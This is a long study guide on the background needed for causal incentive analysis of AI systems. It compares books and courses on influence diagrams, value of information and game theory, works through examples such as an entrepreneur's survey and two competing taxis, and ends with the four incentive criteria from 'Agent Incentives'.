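Even in full, the three chapters make up only 11% of the book. Section 3.3 is useful to anyone who found the Primer too brief on d-separation. Its ten pages cover the rule, why it is correct, and an algorithm for applying it. Most of chapter 22 is about attitudes to risk and ways of finding out what people want. In a training setup the designers have already chosen the reward, so the opening section on expected utility is enough.

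The book's reader's guide suggests a slightly different selection, which doesn't suit incentive analysis. Its core unit stops just before d-separation, and its unit on decision making leaves out sections 23.6 and 23.7, on irrelevant information and the value of information. Those two sections are only seven pages long and are the closest the book comes to the incentive criteria. Section 23.4 relies on variable elimination, a way of summing out variables one at a time, so a reader who wants to follow the algorithm in detail will also need 14 pages from chapter 9.

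Every chapter in the short path has exercises, with asterisks on the harder ones, and the authors offer solutions to some of them online. This gives a reader working alone more help than the Primer does.

### How to solve an influence diagram

Solving an influence diagram means finding the strategy with the highest expected utility. Koller's lecture slides *Maximum Expected Utility* use the example of an entrepreneur who must decide whether to found a company without knowing the state of the market. Not founding it has a utility of 0. The entrepreneur may see a market survey, which is often wrong.

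| Market | Probability | Utility of founding | Survey says poor | Survey says fair | Survey says good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.5 | −7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Good | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Without the survey, founding the company has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−7) + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 2. That is better than 0, so the entrepreneur should go ahead.

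With the survey, the entrepreneur needs a strategy, also called a decision rule. Take the rule "found the company unless the survey says poor". Fixing a rule gives an ordinary Bayesian network, so we can compute the expected utility by averaging. If the entrepreneur founds the company after a "fair" result, that result contributes

0.5 × 0.3 × (−7) + 0.3 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 1.15.

The same sum gives 2.1 for a "good" result. A "poor" result contributes 0, because the entrepreneur doesn't found the company. These contributions already include the probability of each survey result, so we add them without weighting them again. The rule's expected utility is 3.25.

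The last step is to maximise over rules. There are only eight here, so we could try them all. The *PGM Programming Assignment* on decision making, from Koller's online course, starts with this approach and then has students count the rules in general. With two actions and ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 combinations of observations and 2^1024 rules. Choosing the best action for each combination separately is much faster, because it takes only 1,024 comparisons. The entrepreneur's case takes three. Founding the company after a "poor" result would contribute −1.25, which is worse than the 0 from not founding it, and founding it after either of the other results would contribute more than 0, so the rule we tried is the best one.

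*Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) notes that the best rule without randomisation does as well as the best rule with it, so we don't have to consider rules that randomise. This is no longer true in games, where a player may have to be unpredictable.

When there are several decisions, we start by solving the last one. Suppose the entrepreneur must first decide whether to buy the survey, at an invented cost of 1. We have already solved the later decision, which has an expected utility of 3.25 with the survey and 2 without it. Buying the survey therefore gives 3.25 − 1 = 2.25, more than 2, so the entrepreneur should buy it. If the survey cost 1.5, it would not be worth buying.

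Working backwards like this assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, a condition called no forgetting. Without it, the best later choice can depend on the rule used for an earlier one. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and cannot remember its first choice when it makes the second. Its utility is 1 if it goes left both times, 2 if it goes right both times, and 0 otherwise. If we start with going left twice and try to improve one decision at a time, we never reach the better strategy of going right twice, because changing either choice alone reduces the utility from 1 to 0.

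Koller and Friedman teach this one-at-a-time method in section 23.5 and give conditions under which it finds the best strategy. Those conditions depend on which decisions are relevant to which others, an idea that Koller and Milch also use in their multi-agent diagrams. There is probably no fast method that always finds the best strategy. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) proves that deciding whether any strategy beats a given utility is NP-complete, even in diagrams with a very simple structure and at most three values per variable.

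Textbooks and papers on incentives can also differ in how their diagrams show what an agent remembers. The decision analyst Ross Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, assumes that agents forget nothing and leaves out any arrow that follows from this assumption. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) draws every such arrow, so a missing arrow means that the agent cannot use that information. Someone who learns from Shachter and doesn't notice the difference will assume that agents in the newer paper remember things they don't.

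### Requisite observations

An observation is requisite if the agent might need it to make the best choice, given everything else it observes. In one of Shachter's examples, a woman chooses a holiday activity after seeing a weather forecast, and her satisfaction depends on the activity and the weather. The forecast is requisite because it is her only evidence about the weather. If she could see the actual weather before choosing, the forecast would not be requisite, because she would no longer need it to predict her satisfaction.

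We can check this with d-separation. An observation is requisite unless it is d-separated from the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. In the holiday example, the path is forecast ← weather → satisfaction, and knowing the weather blocks it. Likewise, the recommender's model of the user (M) would no longer be requisite if the algorithm could also see the user's original opinions (O).

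The requisite observations can be far fewer than the total. Shachter's *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (1999) gives a diagram in which the agent sees five variables before its third decision but needs only one of them. In a Markov decision process, the agent needs only the current state, even if it remembers its entire history.

For a diagram with several decisions, Shachter again works from the last decision to the first. At each decision, the analyst finds the requisite observations, removes the arrows from the other observations to that decision, and treats the decision as a function of the requisite ones. His Bayes-Ball algorithm does this by sending an imaginary ball around the graph, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size.

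### The value of information in numbers

A requisite observation could still be worthless in a particular case, for example if the woman would choose the same activity whatever the forecast. To find out what an observation is worth, we solve the diagram with and without an arrow from the observation to the decision, and subtract the expected utility without the arrow from the expected utility with it.

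The simplest example has a state S that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, a decision D that is also −1 or 1, and a utility of S × D. The agent wants to match the state. If it observes S, it has four possible rules:

| Rule | Utility if S = −1 | Utility if S = 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose D = S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose D = −S | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always choose 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always choose −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

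The best expected utility is 1. If the agent cannot observe S, only the last two rules are available, and the best expected utility is 0. The value of observing S is therefore 1 − 0 = 1.

This number depends on how accurate the observation is and on the utility function. If the agent sees only a report of S that is right 75% of the time, following the report gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, so the report is worth 0.5. If the observation is perfect but the utility is S + D, the graph stays the same but the information is worthless, because the agent should always choose D = 1 and its expected utility is 1 whether or not it sees S. The graphical test in the alignment tutorials therefore checks only whether an observation might have value.

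The entrepreneur's survey is worth 3.25 − 2 = 1.25, which is also the most the entrepreneur should pay for it if utility is measured in money. An entrepreneur who knew the true state of the market would found the company only in a fair or good market, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.5, so this knowledge is worth 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. Shachter calls this the value of clairvoyance, and it is an upper limit on the value of any survey of the market.

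We can't calculate the value of observing something that the decision affects. For example, a patient can't know whether she will recover before she chooses a treatment, and an arrow from recovery to treatment would create a loop. Shachter separates how she would respond to each treatment, which she can't affect, from whether she recovers, which is a function of those responses and her choice. She could in principle know her responses in advance, so observing them can have a value. A structural causal model separates noise from function in the same way, so a reader who knows chapter 7 of *Causality* will find this familiar.

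### Koller's online course

Koller teaches the same material in three online courses, which make up Coursera's *Probabilistic Graphical Models Specialization*. Their listed hours add up to 171, or about four months at ten hours a week. Only the first course, *Probabilistic Graphical Models 1*, is relevant here. It takes 67 hours and has seven modules.

The modules on Bayesian networks (12 hours) and decision making (22 hours) correspond to the short path through the book. Programming assignments take up 26 of the 34 hours, according to Coursera's breakdown. The decision module has only 61 minutes of video, two half-hour quizzes and one assignment estimated to take 20 hours. Someone who skips the programming could finish both modules in about eight hours.

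The decision assignment is good practice, but its format is dated. Students write Octave or MATLAB functions that compute expected utilities and find the best decision rule, then use them to decide which of three heart tests is worth paying for. One student wrote in 2023 that the assignments were not very hard but difficult to submit. A machine learning researcher could write the same functions in Python and check them against the entrepreneur example, probably in much less than 20 hours.

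The assignment covers only one decision at a time and refers students to the textbook for more. The course also has no module on interventions or counterfactuals, so it can't replace a causality book.

### Shorter books and a free chapter

*Bayesian Networks and Decision Graphs* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2007) covers Bayesian networks and influence diagrams in 447 pages. Its equivalent of the short path through Koller and Friedman is chapter 2 and sections 9.1 to 9.4, 10.1, 11.1 and 11.2. Both paths are about 80 pages, so choosing the shorter book doesn't save any reading.

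It may be easier reading, though. The publisher recommends the book for self-study as well as courses, and quotes several reviewers who praise it as readable and practical. This is only modest evidence, because the publisher chose the quotes and some are about the first edition. The book also gives much more of its space to influence diagrams, with three of its eleven chapters on decisions. Its weakness for incentive analysis is its thin coverage of causality, with only a very short section on interventions. *Bayesian Networks and Influence Diagrams* (Kjærulff and Madsen, 2012) is another guide to building and analysing these diagrams, and is 382 pages long.

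Shachter's chapter is the best short source. The free draft is 38 pages long, and the half on decisions is only 17 pages. It covers requisite observations, the value of information and the backwards method, with examples from medicine and oil drilling. It has no exercises and assumes some knowledge of decision analysis, but a reader who has understood the entrepreneur example should be able to follow it.

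Shachter also explains what makes an influence diagram causal. In one example, a vehicle needs a full tank to complete a mission, and a gauge shows how full the tank is. The graphs gauge ← tank → mission and gauge → tank → mission imply the same independences. But if we could set the gauge by hand, the second graph would wrongly predict that moving the needle fills the tank. Shachter calls a network causal if we can turn any variable into a decision by cutting the arrows into it and still have a correct influence diagram. This definition is very close to the idea behind a causal influence diagram.

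| Source | Length | Part needed | Practice | Free? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and Friedman | 1,231 pages | about 80 pages | exercises, some with solutions | no ($135) | 1, part of 4 and 8 |
| Koller's first course | 67 hours | 34 hours | quizzes and programming | free trial | 1, part of 4 and 7 |
| Jensen and Nielsen | 447 pages | about 80 pages | exercises | no | 1, part of 4 |
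| Shachter | 38 pages | 17 pages on decisions | none | yes | 1, part of 4 |

### What Pearl covers and Koller and Friedman do not

Koller and Friedman cover causality in Chapter 21, which has 48 pages on topics including interventions, rules for identifying their effects, and ways of learning causal models. Only five pages are about counterfactuals, and three of those are on twinned networks. These networks place the actual and hypothetical cases side by side with the same noise, so that a reader can apply d-separation to a counterfactual question. Anyone who has read the Primer can skip the rest of the chapter, while other readers will find it too compressed to learn from and will still need Pearl for the formal definition of a counterfactual, the axioms, and the separation of direct from indirect effects.

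Koller and Friedman teach how to represent an agent's choices and goals, find its best strategy and calculate the value of what it observes. In the recommender example, their methods can work out which posts get the most clicks and how much the algorithm gains from its model of the user. Pearl's methods can work out what a particular user would have believed had the algorithm shown her different posts. An analyst who wants to know whether the algorithm has an incentive to change her opinions needs both, to find a strategy that gets the most clicks and to check whether it does so by changing her opinions.

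## Which game theory text or course is enough?

Koller and Friedman's methods find the best strategy for a single agent, so solving a small game (task 5) requires other techniques. The quickest way to learn them is probably to study four of the seven topics in *Game Theory*, a Coursera course by Matthew Jackson, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham. That would take about 12 hours. The best companion is *Essentials of Game Theory* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2008), an 88-page book with the same structure as the course. The longer books have more proofs and exercises, but much of their extra material covers topics that incentive analysts seldom use.

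### Two taxis that choose at the same time

The driverless taxis from the first section, which choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, make a good test of task 5, because a small change in the rules changes the answer. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. Fox and colleagues give these payoffs, with the first taxi's before the second's:

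| | Second taxi: expensive | Second taxi: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| First taxi: expensive | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First taxi: cheap | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

A table like this is the game's normal form. Suppose neither taxi can see the other's choice. If the other taxi is at the expensive hotel, a taxi gets 3 at the cheap hotel and 2 at the expensive one. If the other is at the cheap hotel, it gets 5 at the expensive hotel and 1 at the cheap one. Each taxi does better at the hotel the other has not chosen, so there are two pure equilibria, in which neither taxi randomises. In each, the taxi at the expensive hotel gets 5 and the other gets 3.

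There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both taxis randomise. Let p be the probability that the other taxi picks the expensive hotel. Then the two choices pay:

- expensive: 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p
- cheap: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

A taxi has no reason to randomise unless both choices have the same expected payoff. Setting 5 − 3p equal to 1 + 2p gives p = 0.8. Each taxi therefore picks the expensive hotel 80% of the time, for an expected payoff of 5 − 3 × 0.8 = 2.6.

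A player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs, though beginners often expect them to depend on the player's own. If the first taxi's payoff of 5 rose to 9, the first taxi would still pick the expensive hotel 80% of the time. The second taxi would pick it more often, about 89% of the time, because that would make the first taxi indifferent again.

The mixed equilibrium is bad for both taxis. They end up at the same hotel 68% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 2.6, less than it would get in its worse pure equilibrium. They could do better with a shared signal, such as a public coin toss that sends one taxi to each hotel. Each would then expect 4, and neither could gain by going to the other hotel instead. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

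### The same taxis, one after the other

Now suppose the first taxi stops and the second sees where before choosing. The extensive form represents this as a tree, with one branch for each choice by the first taxi and a decision for the second taxi on each branch. A strategy for the second taxi has to cover both branches, including the one that play never reaches. That gives it four strategies:

| Second taxi's strategy | First taxi picks expensive | First taxi picks cheap |
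|---|---|---|
| Always pick expensive | 2, 2 | **3, 5** |
| Copy the first taxi | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Pick the other hotel | **5, 3** | 3, 5 |
| Always pick cheap | **5, 3** | 1, 1 |

The three pure Nash equilibria are in bold. The first taxi chooses the column and the second chooses the row. A cell is an equilibrium if the first taxi couldn't get more in the other cell of the same row, and the second taxi couldn't get more in any other cell of the same column.

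Only one of the three is subgame-perfect. As the Ohio State lecture notes *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* explain, the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, even one that they never lead to. Here, each of the second taxi's decisions starts a subgame. In a finite game where everyone sees every move, we can find the subgame-perfect equilibria by backward induction, the same method that we used for the entrepreneur's two decisions:

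1. If the first taxi is at the expensive hotel, the second gets 3 at the cheap one and 2 at the expensive one, so it picks cheap.
2. If the first taxi is at the cheap hotel, the second gets 5 at the expensive one and 1 at the cheap one, so it picks expensive.
3. The first taxi can predict both responses. It gets 5 by picking expensive and 3 by picking cheap, so it picks expensive.

The second taxi's strategy is therefore to pick the other hotel, and the payoffs are 5 and 3.

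In the equilibrium with payoffs of 3 and 5, the second taxi threatens to go to the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does, so the first taxi settles for the cheap one. But if the first taxi went to the expensive hotel anyway, the second taxi would get 2 by carrying out its threat, when it could get 3. Fox and colleagues call this a non-credible threat.

The fault in the remaining equilibrium is easier to miss because play is the same as in the subgame-perfect one. The second taxi's strategy is always to pick the cheap hotel, so if the first taxi went there, the second would follow and get a payoff of 1 instead of the 5 available at the other hotel. The first taxi never goes to the cheap hotel, so the second never actually makes this bad choice.

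This reasoning assumes that the second taxi can still choose when its turn comes. Suppose instead that its operator has installed software that always picks the expensive hotel, cannot change it, and has shown the code to the first taxi's operator. The threat is now credible, and the first taxi should pick the cheap hotel. This is a different game, in which the second taxi's operator moves first by choosing the software. An analyst of AI systems has to decide which game describes the real situation, and solving either game will not settle that.

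Readers can practice on Follow the Leader, a game in Rasmusen's lecture slides (2014) that also has three pure equilibria, only one of them reasonable. A leader and then a follower each pick "large" or "small". In a version with invented payoffs, each player gets 2 if both pick large, 1 if both pick small and 0 otherwise, so the follower should copy the leader and the leader should pick large. The exercise is to find the other two equilibria and explain what is wrong with them.

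If the second taxi cannot see the first, its two decision points belong to one information set, a group of points that the player cannot tell apart. Under Rasmusen's definition, a subgame can start only where the players know which point they have reached, so the second taxi's decision is no longer a subgame. The game is again the one in which both taxis choose at once.

### When seeing more makes an agent worse off

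The taxi example also shows why the value of information is harder to calculate in a game. A single agent cannot lose by observing something for free, because it can ignore what it sees. In a game, it can lose, because other players may respond to its ability to observe.

Suppose the taxis choose at the same time and have settled on the equilibrium in which the second taxi goes to the expensive hotel and gets 5. The second taxi then gets a camera that shows where the first has stopped, and the first taxi knows about the camera. They now play the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the second taxi gets 3, which is 2 less than it got without the camera. Promising to ignore the camera would not help, because the first taxi has no reason to believe the promise.

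If the taxis had been randomising, the camera would have raised the second taxi's payoff from 2.6 to 3. The observation is therefore worth −2 or 0.4 to the second taxi, depending on which equilibrium the taxis were in before. The single-agent calculation in Koller and Friedman can't be applied to a game unchanged.

### The Coursera course and its short textbook

Coursera lists the course by Jackson and colleagues as taking two weeks at ten hours a week, with 52 videos and 15 assignments. The seven topics are normal-form games, mixed equilibria, other solution concepts, extensive-form games, repeated games, Bayesian games and coalitional games. Each topic has about an hour and a half of video, according to the instructors' page for *Game Theory I*. Students need to know what a conditional probability is and how to take a derivative, as any machine learning researcher does.

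An incentive analyst needs the topics on normal-form games, mixed strategies, extensive-form games and Bayesian games. In a Bayesian game, players have private information about the payoffs. The job market from the first section is an example, since only the worker knows their own temperament. These four of the seven topics should take a little under 12 of the 20 hours.

The main reason to take the course instead of just reading is its graded problem sets, short quizzes and final exam. Linköping University uses all seven weeks of lectures in two weeks of its own course on multiagent systems, and adds an exercise set and a seminar. Its teachers evidently consider the lectures good enough for computer science students, though perhaps only with extra practice.

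In their 2008 announcement of *Essentials of Game Theory*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham write that everyone should be able to learn basic game theory in under 100 pages. Chapters 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 cover the four topics above. The book leaves out proofs and methods for computing equilibria in large games. It is free through some university libraries. The course page lists a price of $5 for everyone else, which may be out of date because the page names an earlier publisher.

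### Three longer books

Leyton-Brown and Shoham took *Essentials* from their much longer *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2008), which has 504 pages and includes the proofs. Readers who don't want to buy *Essentials* can use the authors' free electronic copy of the longer book, an uncorrected manuscript whose page numbers differ from the printed version's. According to Leyton-Brown's teaching page, chapter 3 of *Multiagent Systems* covers chapters 1 to 3 of *Essentials*, and chapter 5 covers chapters 4 and 5. Bayesian games are in chapter 6 of *Multiagent Systems*, although the page lists chapter 5 again, apparently by mistake.

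Rob Ashmore, who reviewed *Multiagent Systems* for the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications in 2011, liked its clear tone and thought the game theory chapters could have been a book of their own. He also noted that it has no exercises apart from an occasional "Do you see why?" Instructors share exercises on the book's *Instructional Resources* page but are asked not to post solutions, so the Coursera problem sets are better for someone studying alone.

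*A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) is a 352-page graduate textbook that is free to download after registering on the authors' website. It has more than 100 exercises, many of them challenging according to the preface, which also recommends that instructors add easier ones. The book's web page now offers a solution manual along with the full text, although the preface reserves the solutions for instructors. The book is therefore the best free choice for a reader who wants hard problems with answers.

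Osborne and Rubinstein designed the whole book for 28 classes of 90 minutes, or 42 hours. An incentive analyst needs about 60 pages of it: chapter 2 on Nash equilibrium, section 3.1 on mixed strategies, sections 6.1 and 6.2 on games where everyone sees every move, and chapter 11 on games with hidden moves. The precise definitions and full proofs prepare the reader well for task 8, following a proof in a current paper. The book gives no practice in turning a real system into a game, which Osborne and Rubinstein describe as an art that needs its own book.

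*Game Theory* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2020) is the most thorough of the three, at 1,050 pages. It proves every theorem and has worked examples throughout, but it isn't free, and only instructors get the solution manual. A reader can use the table of contents to pick out about 77 pages on game trees, Nash equilibrium, mixed strategies and subgame-perfect equilibrium, including six on the value of information in games, the subject of the camera example. The same chapters have almost as many pages of exercises. The book is worth borrowing from a library for someone who got the taxi game wrong and wants many more problems like it.

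### How far the notation is from machine learning

Most of the vocabulary translates directly:

| Game theory | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| player | agent |
| payoff | reward or return |
| behaviour strategy | stochastic policy |
| information set | situations in which the agent has the same information |
| stochastic game, or Markov game | Markov decision process with several agents |

"Mixed strategy" is the term most likely to mislead. A player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game starts, whereas a player with a behaviour strategy randomises separately at each decision. The difference matters for agents that forget. The forgetful agent in the previous section got 1 for going left twice, 2 for going right twice and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 1.5 if it tosses one coin beforehand to choose between "left twice" and "right twice", but only 0.75 if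 it tosses a new coin at each decision. Kuhn's theorem, which Maschler and colleagues cover in a separate chapter, shows that the two kinds of strategy can achieve the same results for agents that remember everything they have seen and done.

Their book's notation is also the furthest from that of machine learning. The book opens with eight pages of notation, in which a subscript identifies the player and a superscript gives the time. Fox and colleagues use a superscript for the player and a subscript for one of that player's decisions, so a reader who goes straight from one to the other may mistake a player for a time step. Osborne and Rubinstein often use preferences between outcomes instead of numerical rewards, which takes some getting used to but is not difficult. *Multiagent Systems* is closer to machine learning, with a computer science perspective and an appendix on Markov decision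 processes.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, is the closest of all, since it introduces games as models of settings where several agents learn. It starts with normal-form games, then adds states that change over time, and then limits what each agent can observe. Reinforcement learning students will recognise the parallel with the progression from bandits to Markov decision processes to partially observable ones. Its chapter on solution concepts helps with task 5, but the book as a whole suits readers who plan to train several agents better than those who plan to draw diagrams of them.

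### The Cooperative AI Foundation's reading list and course

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, has already chosen short extracts from two of these books. Its *Intermediate Game Theory* list gives a word count for each:

| Topic | Reading | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form games | Albrecht and colleagues, chapter 3 up to 3.3 | 1,800 |
| Extensive-form games | *Multiagent Systems*, 5.1 up to 5.1.3 | 1,500 |
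| Repeated games | *Multiagent Systems*, 6.1 without 6.1.3 | 2,300 |
| Solution concepts | *Multiagent Systems*, 3.3 up to 3.3.3 | 1,400 |
| Solution concepts | Albrecht and colleagues, chapter 4 up to 4.2, and 4.4 | 2,900 |
| Markov games | *Multiagent Systems*, 6.2 without 6.2.3 | 1,100 |
| Markov games | Albrecht and colleagues, 3.3 and 3.4 | 3,000 |

This comes to 14,000 words, or about two and a half hours at 100 words a minute, a guess at a reasonable pace for technical text. The list continues with a 12-minute video and 3,800 words on fictitious play and regret matching, two ways players can learn from repeated play. The next items are introductions to neural networks, reinforcement learning and language models, which a machine learning researcher can skip.

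The extracts stop just before two sections of *Multiagent Systems* that task 5 depends on, section 3.3.3 on finding Nash equilibria and section 5.1.3 on subgame-perfect equilibrium. Someone who follows the list exactly will learn what an equilibrium is, but may not be able to find the 80% in the taxi game or explain what is wrong with the second taxi's threat. Adding those two sections fixes most of this. The list also has nothing on Bayesian games, so the job market example requires chapter 7 of *Essentials* or the Coursera lectures.

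Only one of the eight topics in the foundation's eight-week online course, *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, is game theory. The others include large systems of agents, the use of AI to help people cooperate, and ways work on cooperation could backfire. The course most recently ran from 6 July to 28 August 2026 and took 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week, or 36 to 44 hours in total, including a weekly 90-minute discussion group. The curriculum is also online for studying alone, and the foundation estimates three to four hours for each section.

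The game theory unit, *Mixed Motive Settings*, has two hours of required work, mostly on recognising when agents' interests partly conflict. For example, students sort real situations into cooperative, competitive and mixed ones, but they don't have to solve any games. An optional half-hour exercise is more useful for incentive analysis. Students take a situation, such as several people fishing from the same lake to feed their families, write it as a Markov game, and decide what each person can observe. This resembles task 3, drawing a diagram of a training setup, because students have to choose the variables. The course is a good way to find a research problem and meet people who work on it, but it doesn't teach task 5.

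| Resource | Length | Part needed | Practice | Free? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursera course | about 20 hours | about 12 hours | problem sets, quizzes, exam | included in Coursera Plus | 5 |
| *Essentials* | 88 pages | chapters 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 | use the Coursera problems | through some libraries | 5 |
| *Multiagent Systems* | 504 pages | chapters 3 and 5, part of 6 | shared online, no solutions | yes | 5, part of 8 |
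| Osborne and Rubinstein | 352 pages | about 60 pages | over 100 exercises, solutions | yes | 5, part of 8 |
| Maschler and colleagues | 1,050 pages | about 77 pages | exercises in every chapter | no | 5, part of 4 and 8 |

None of these resources is enough for task 6 (finding which decisions depend on which), because the test uses d-separation, which game theory courses do not normally teach.

### Topics that can wait, and for whom they cannot

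Maschler and colleagues spend about 190 pages on coalitional games and nearly 60 on auctions. Most incentive analysts can skip both, because they study agents that each pursue their own utility under rules the designers have already set.

Coalitional game theory is about what groups can achieve by acting together and how they might divide the gains. If the two taxi companies could sign a binding contract and pay each other, they would always send their taxis to different hotels, for a total of 8. Without a contract, each company can guarantee itself an average of 2.6 by picking the expensive hotel 40% of the time, whatever the other does. Neither company therefore has reason to refuse a division of the 8 that gives both at least 2.6. Someone who studies whether AI systems could make and enforce agreements with one another needs this material early. Anyone dividing credit among team members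 will need the Shapley value, which is the average of what a member adds to the group over every order in which the members could join.

Auctions show how rules can give participants a reason to be honest. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an AI agent bids for computing time that is worth 10 to it. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the agent wins but pays more than the time is worth. Bidding 8 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then the agent loses time it could have bought for less than 10. Its best bid is therefore 10, the true value. A researcher who wants to design a market for AI agents, or a training scheme that rewards several systems for truthful reports, should read about auctions and then mechanism design, the general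 study of such rules.

Someone who studies collusion needs repeated games, but someone who analyses a single training run can leave them for later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, confessing is the only equilibrium if the game is played once. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability q of another, and that both players stay silent until someone confesses, after which both always confess. A player who stays silent serves 1/(1 − q) years on average. One who confesses serves nothing for this round but two years for every later one, or 2q/(1 − q) on average. Silence is therefore at least as good whenever q is 0.5 or more. Two pricing algorithms that compete every day could keep prices high in the same way, with a price cut in place of a confession, but an analyst who modelled only one day would conclude that they had no reason to.

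## What do the alignment tutorials on causal incentives teach?

The books and courses described so far teach the components of an incentive analysis, but none of them teaches task 4, applying the incentive criteria, which newcomers have to learn from alignment researchers. The 2021 paper *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, is still the best source. It defines four criteria and applies them to two examples in nine pages, including references. Someone who already knows d-separation and counterfactuals could probably read it and redo both examples by hand in five or six hours, though that is a guess. The same research group's tutorial slides are easier to read but explain only two of the four criteria.

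### The sequence, the tutorial and the paper

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* is a sequence of Alignment Forum posts on topics including agency, incentives, generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown). In the opening post, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues promise to keep jargon to a minimum so that researchers from many backgrounds can follow. They argue that many ideas in AI safety are fundamentally causal. Manipulation, for instance, is about how one party influenced another's beliefs or actions. The post takes about five minutes to read and has no mathematics or exercises. The next post introduces Pearl's causal models and extends them to agents, so anyone who has worked through the Primer will already know much of it.

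The tutorial took place on 31 July 2023 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) and is available as slides and a video. It has the same aims as the sequence, and its closing list of questions about agents also appears in the sequence's opening post. Everitt covered causality and generalisation, Carey covered fairness, unethical influence and human control, and Fox covered agents and games. Carey's part is the one to watch for task 4. It explains response incentives and instrumental control incentives with a diagram each, but value of control appears only as a label on an overview slide. One slide uses d-separation without defining it. The closest the tutorial comes to an exercise is asking the audience to consider, during the 15-minute break, what an agent is. The slides don't list a running time, but a session with one break probably lasted two to three hours.

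*Agent Incentives* has no exercises either, but its two examples can serve as exercises. The reader can copy each diagram without the marked incentives, apply the criteria, and compare the results with the figures. Most of the harder proofs are in a supplement. Chapter 3 of Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), is an extended version of the paper. At 37 pages, it is much less compressed, and it adds sections on intent and side effects.

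The 2021 paper is still current. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites it for both of its examples and lists later work that used the same kind of model to define honesty, deception and manipulation.

| Resource | Length | Assumes | Practice | Free? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post sequence | about 5 minutes for the opening post | very little | none in the opening post | yes | background |
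| UAI tutorial | probably 2 to 3 hours | d-separation | none | yes | part of 4 |
| *Agent Incentives* | 9 pages | probability | two worked examples | yes | 4, part of 8 |
| Carey's thesis, chapter 3 | 37 pages | probability | the same two examples | yes | 4, part of 8 |

### The four criteria

All four apply to a causal influence diagram with one decision. In the definitions below, D is the decision, U is the utility and X is the variable we are asking about.

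X has value of information if seeing it before deciding would raise the agent's best expected utility, as the survey did for the entrepreneur. To test for this, we add an arrow from X to D and check whether X is then requisite. X is requisite if it is not d-separated from the utilities that D affects, given D and the agent's other observations. As before, this test doesn't work for anything downstream of D.

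There is a response incentive on X if every optimal strategy responds to X, meaning that some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one case. To test for one, we first delete the arrows into D from any observations that are not requisite, which gives what Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction. We then look for a directed path from X to D, which is a path that follows the arrows. The agent doesn't have to see X itself, as long as X affects something the agent sees and may need.

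X has value of control if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by choosing both its own strategy and the function for X, which can be any function of the same parents. The test is whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to U. The test does not depend on whether the agent can affect X.

The instrumental control incentive adds that condition. Let X(d) be the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d, and let U(X(d)) be the utility if the agent makes its actual decision but X takes the value X(d). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal strategy, there is some d for which

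E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is something the agent might observe. In words, the agent's utility depends on the effect that its decision has on X. The test is the simplest of the four: is there a directed path from D to U that passes through X?

| Criterion | Question | Graph test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent gain from seeing X? | After adding X → D, X is requisite |
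| Response incentive | Does every optimal decision depend on X? | Minimal reduction has a directed path X → … → D |
| Value of control | Would the agent gain from setting X? | Minimal reduction has a directed path X → … → U |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent gain or lose utility through its effect on X? | Graph has a directed path D → … → X → … → U |

Carey explains value of information and value of control with a guessing game. An agent scores 1 if it correctly guesses how a fair coin has landed and 0 if it guesses wrong. If the coin is hidden, the agent's expected score is 0.5. Seeing the coin would raise this to 1, so the coin's value of information is 0.5. Being able to place the coin heads up would also raise it to 1, so its value of control is 0.5. The game also helps explain response incentives and instrumental control incentives. It has no response incentive, because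 a hidden coin cannot affect the guess, and no instrumental control incentive, because the guess cannot affect the coin.

If the agent can see the coin, every optimal strategy changes its guess when the coin changes, so there is a response incentive. The value of control falls to 0, since the agent already wins every time.

### A grade predictor that responds to race

In the first example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. Everitt and colleagues assume that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the student's education, and that education determines the university grade. Gender affects none of these. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction. The arrows are:

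- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade
- gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

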